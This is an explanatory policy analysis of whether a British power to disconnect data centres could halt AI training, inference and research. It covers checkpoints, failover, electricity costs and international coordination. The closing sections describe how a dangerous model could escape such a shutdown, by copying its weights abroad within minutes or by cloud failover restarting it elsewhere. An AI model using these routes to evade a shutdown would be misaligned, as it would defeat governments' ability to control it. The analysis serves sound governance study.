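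Electricity forecasts give another rough guide. Clark and colleagues say data centres' electricity use should rise four-fold by 2030. NESO forecasts average use of 620 MW this year, so a four-fold rise would bring it to about 2.5 GW, an increase of nearly 1.9 GW. If the new sites ran at three-quarters of capacity, as DSIT appears to assume, they would need about 2.5 GW of new capacity, or about 3% of the queue. If they ran at a third of capacity, like existing data centres, they would need nearly 6 GW, or about 8%.

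The lower figure is more plausible because AI data centres usually run closer to full power. Some of that capacity would not be for AI. Clark and colleagues start from a higher estimate of current use than NESO, which could raise both results by about half. Even then, the lower result would remain well short of 6 GW for AI. The forecast could also be too high, as NESO's estimate for 2023 was.

Transferring contracts changes which developer gets the power but adds none to the grid, so it would not close this gap by itself. The government would reach 6 GW only if network companies built faster or far more data centres generated their own electricity.

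## What a disconnection would and would not stop

The chips in a data centre would stop if the network operator, acting on a lawful section 96 direction, opened every circuit into the site and the site had no standby generation or had burned all its diesel. Whether the AI work would also stop depends on what the chips were doing and whether someone could continue the work on other machines.

### Training a frontier model

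After a power cut, engineers can resume a training run from its last saved copy, or checkpoint. A checkpoint holds the model's numerical values (its parameters), the extra figures the training software needs to adjust them, and a record of how far the run has got through its data.

Developers save their progress often because large clusters keep breaking down. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100 chips. It had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours, according to *MoFa* (2025). If engineers save every 30 minutes, a failure comes on average 15 minutes after the last save, and the chips must repeat 4,096 chip-hours of work, as *Checkmate* (2025) calculates. That is about 0.02% of the whole run.

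Saving takes time as well, so engineers look for the interval that wastes the least time. They usually use the Young/Daly formula, which sets the interval at √(2δM), where δ is the time a save takes and M is the average time between failures. If a save takes one minute and a failure comes every 180 minutes, the best interval is √360, or about 19 minutes. Some teams save less often. According to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), engineers running 504 chips saved every 2.2 hours during one stage and lost an average of 0.98 hours to each of 23 abnormal stops.

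A disconnection would therefore destroy an hour or so of work in a run that lasts weeks or months. It might destroy none if the site had generators, because the staff could make a last save before shutting down.

Some of the industry's defences against failure would not help in a disconnection. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, keeps spare machines ready and spreads backups so that one fault cannot destroy them all, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). *PHOENIX* (2026) proposes swapping in replacements without restarting the whole job. These methods deal with broken machines, but a disconnection would also shut down any spares in the same building, so the developer would also need a checkpoint stored elsewhere.

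A checkpoint for a model of Llama 3's size would be about 4.9 terabytes, assuming 12 bytes per parameter, and a 10-gigabit-per-second line could send it abroad in about 65 minutes. The training data may take longer, but a developer can copy it in advance.

Finding the chips is harder. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of them in one place, and they are usually already in use. If the new chips are of a different make, engineers may have to adapt and retest the software. Even on identical chips, restarting takes time because the chips have to reconnect to one another. *FFTrainer* (2025) reports that this step takes up to 1,000 seconds with 2,048 chips, and the time grows with cluster size.

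A developer could instead spread a training run across countries from the start. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) reports training one model on supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands, using a method that lets sites join and leave without losing or repeating any training data. Cutting off one site would slow such a run without stopping it. But the model had only 0.6 billion parameters, and Llama 3 has more than 600 times as many, so the experiment is weak evidence about frontier training.

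### Running models for British users

Large cloud services keep copies of a popular model at several sites. Software checks which sites are responding and sends each new request to one with spare capacity. When a site loses power, its requests in progress fail, it stops responding to the checks, and the software sends later requests elsewhere. Many users would only have to resend their request.

Distance matters little for a chatbot. Light in a cable takes about 0.06 seconds to travel from London to Virginia and back, while a model may take several seconds to write its answer. The delay matters more for a voice assistant, or for an agent that makes hundreds of short requests in a row.

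The effect of disconnecting a British site depends on the developer's spare capacity elsewhere. Suppose a developer runs a model at ten equal sites, one of them in Britain. If each site is 80% busy, losing the British one raises the other nine to about 89%, and the service continues. If each is 95% busy, the other nine would need to run at about 106% of capacity, so some users would wait longer or receive error messages until the developer found more chips.

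Much of what British customers use already runs abroad. A Microsoft executive said in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026) that about 1,500 of the company's roughly 10,000 AI services run in Britain. The other 8,500 or so would keep working after a British disconnection, if customers could still reach them.

The customers most at risk are those whose contracts or legal duties keep their data in Britain. Their provider could not send the work to Virginia. It could use a second British site if it had one. Otherwise the service would stop until the power came back or the customer agreed to let the data leave.

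### Researchers in London with computers abroad

A Google DeepMind researcher in London can start a training run on chips in the United States with only a laptop and a network connection. Disconnecting a British data centre would not affect the run. Cutting power to the researcher's office would have little effect, because staff could work from home and the run would continue without them.

The cut could accidentally cause some disruption. Internet companies link their networks inside data centres, several of them in London's Docklands, so disconnecting one of those buildings might slow or break the researcher's connection until traffic took another route.

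To stop this kind of research, a government would have to act on the company or its accounts. The American government has already shown that this can work from a distance, without disconnecting any electricity supply. In June 2026, Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI* reported that the Trump administration had barred all non-Americans from accessing the latest models from the American developer Anthropic. The order also shut out the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests AI models.

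### Public research on British supercomputers

Public research would be the easiest AI work to stop and among the hardest to move to another machine. A university team with time on Isambard-AI usually has no contract for other chips. It could restart from a checkpoint, but only after someone allocated it time elsewhere.

Demand for those places is high. The government's Sovereign AI Fund received more than 200 applications for over 67 million chip-hours in three months, according to TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece*, an opinion article by an employee of the computing company io.net. Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips could supply about 48 million chip-hours in a year, running nonstop. British researchers can also apply to use European supercomputers through Britain's membership of the EuroHPC partnership, but they would compete with other applicants.

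Companies use Isambard-AI too. Cosine is building a coding tool on it for banks, infrastructure companies and national-security customers, according to ITPro. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) promises the AI Security Institute its own share of the public machines. A minister who disconnected those machines because of a dangerous model might therefore stop the tests that could show how dangerous it was.

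### Hospitals and businesses in the same building

The worst losses may have nothing to do with AI. In July 2022 two data centres serving one NHS trust failed during a heatwave. Most clinical computer systems went down at three hospitals, and the trust had £1.4 million in unplanned technology costs, according to the government's *Data centres* policy paper (2026). Having two sites did not protect the trust, because the heatwave affected both.

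The paper also says that 62% of large British businesses rely on data centre services, and that ten operators control two-thirds of the capacity in use. A single building can therefore hold the records of many unrelated organisations. Those that pay for a live copy elsewhere would recover in minutes, while others might need days to restore from backups.

### If the cut came today

The AI clusters that analysts have counted in Britain total about 99 MW, and their chips are equivalent to about 120,000 H100s. If a minister disconnected them all for two weeks, the world would lose about 40 million H100-hours of computing. All the world's AI chips, at the January 2026 estimate, could do that much work in under three hours.

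On the public evidence, no frontier developer would lose a training run. Google DeepMind's researchers would keep using chips abroad, and OpenAI has paused the British project where it planned to run its models. Users of Isambard-AI and Dawn would lose two weeks of computing time, as would Nebius customers who have no space at its foreign sites, including any British start-ups training their own smaller models.

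Copies of frontier models probably also run in the ordinary cloud data centres around Slough and London, which are mostly outside the 99 MW. To stop those copies, the minister would have to cut off much of the rest of the data-centre estate, which draws about 620 MW on average, mostly for other work. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic would lose British capacity for the two weeks, but most of their users might notice a problem for only a few minutes. Hospital and payment systems without a second site could be down for the full two weeks.

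The minister would get very little for this. Only a model with no copy outside the disconnected buildings would actually stop.

### If the cut came in 2030

Suppose the government has reached its target of 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, and one 500 MW site is training a frontier model. This is a generous assumption, since Computer Weekly's *Data dive* found in June 2026 that Britain was on course for 4.9 GW of data centres of all kinds.

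Nscale still intends to build at Loughton, where the first 50 MW of its original plan was to house 23,040 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to ITPro's *Microsoft pulls plug on Essex data center development over power supply*. That is about 2.2 kW per chip, so 500 MW would power about 230,000. Suppose they all work on one 90-day run that is saved every hour, and the minister disconnects the site on day 45.

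The average loss of saved progress would be half an hour, or 115,000 chip-hours. If the site stayed off for two weeks, the chips would also stand idle for 77 million chip-hours, so almost all the harm to the developer would come from the wait. How long the wait lasted would depend on what else the developer had:

| The developer's choice | Run finishes on | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the power to return after 14 days | Day 104 | 14 days |
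| Take a week to move to an equally large site abroad | Day 97 | 7 days |
| Take a week to move to a site half the size | Day 142 | 52 days |

If only the half-size site were available, the developer would do better to wait unless it expected the disconnection to last more than 52 days. Moving would also displace work at the other site, so a developer might lose progress on a second model to rescue the first. A developer with no other site would have to wait until the minister allowed the power back on or it could rent enough chips.

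Only the developer training at the site would lose a frontier training run. Other frontier developers would be affected only if they ran models there. If 100 MW of the site served users, other British sites could probably absorb the work. According to a UK government annex on computing demand, running generative AI models could account for up to 62% of British demand by 2035. If the share were already that high in 2030, about 3.7 GW would be used to run models, and the remaining sites would have to take on less than 3% more work. Customers who had to keep their data in Britain would then be better off than they are today.

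A cut to all 6 GW would force services needing 3.7 GW to find chips abroad at once. For comparison, 3.7 GW is more than a third of the power that all the world's AI chips needed at the start of 2026. The world will have more chips by 2030, but they are unlikely to be idle. The government also plans a twenty-fold increase in public AI computing by 2030, to the equivalent of about 105,000 H100s, so a cut then would take access away from many more researchers than a cut today.

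A long disconnection could also lead the developer to leave Britain permanently. In evidence to the Business and Trade Committee, the trade body techUK cited an estimate that electricity for a 100 MW data centre costs £220 million a year in Britain, £67 million in Sweden and £55 million in the United States. At those prices, moving 500 MW of computing to the United States would save about £825 million a year, roughly ten times the largest discount the government has offered in an AI Growth Zone. A developer that had already paid to move its training might have little reason to return.

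### Computing power as a lever

Some researchers argue that governments can influence AI most effectively through the hardware it needs. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) bases this argument on four properties. Large clusters are detectable, because they need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Access to chips is excludable, because someone without a chip cannot use it, whereas anyone can copy a program. Computing is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and operations. The supply chain is concentrated, because few companies can make the most advanced chips or the machines that produce them.

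Electricity shares the first three properties. A network operator knows where a 500 MW customer is, can cut it off and can measure what it uses. But it lacks the fourth, because almost every country generates electricity, and a developer refused it in Britain can buy it in Norway. The developer would find it much harder to replace chips that a government had stopped it from buying. A section 96 direction also leaves the developer owning its chips and would not prevent it from installing them elsewhere.

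The government argued against the proposed shutdown power on the grounds that a cut in one country only moves the work elsewhere. Its roadmap says that training is "generally less dependent on location". A host government has legal authority over a data centre on its territory, but *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2025), a review of 775 data centres outside the United States, points out that this does not necessarily give it control of the infrastructure or the data.

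Moving can be slow and expensive, though. TechRadar reported that rents for Nvidia's latest chips rose by nearly half in two months in 2026, and that one start-up had to wait three extra months for chips because a larger customer had offered three times the price. The same shortage would slow anyone trying to leave Britain in a hurry, and it would hurt small companies much more than frontier developers. A disconnection might therefore hold back the companies that worry ministers least, because a frontier developer may have chips in several countries and can outbid others for more.

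A direction to disconnect is most effective against a model that exists only on British machines. Disconnecting them stops it completely, whether it is a university's experiment or an AI system built to attack hospitals. It does not stop a copy running abroad. At two bytes per parameter, a model of Llama 3's size takes up about 0.8 terabytes, which someone could send abroad in 11 minutes over a 10-gigabit line. If the model ran on a cloud service, the software that protects customers from power cuts might automatically restart it abroad, so the minister would also need the cloud company to block the restart.

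Disconnecting a developer with one large British site would delay its work. In the 2030 example, the delay could last from a week to several months, depending on where the developer could find other chips. That could be useful if the government needed time to test a model or negotiate with its owner. But it would not make the developer abandon the model, and the developer could prepare for the next disconnection by renting space abroad.

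If several countries acted together, the work would have fewer places to go. AI computing is concentrated enough to make this possible in principle. TechRadar reports that an Oxford University study found only 32 countries host specialised AI data centres. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes a "Compute North" of countries with enough hardware to develop AI, while others can mainly run finished models or have no significant AI computing.

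The effect of a disconnection would depend mostly on the United States, which has received about 72% of the AI computing power installed since 2022. If every country except the United States and China cut off its data centres at once, about 82% of that computing power would keep running. An agreement that included the United States would cover most of that power, and Washington could also give orders to American companies that run data centres elsewhere. TechRadar reports that Andy Burnham announced an AI partnership with the United States at the UN General Assembly to protect critical national infrastructure. The two governments could use it to agree how each would respond if a dangerous system moved from one country's data centres to the other's.
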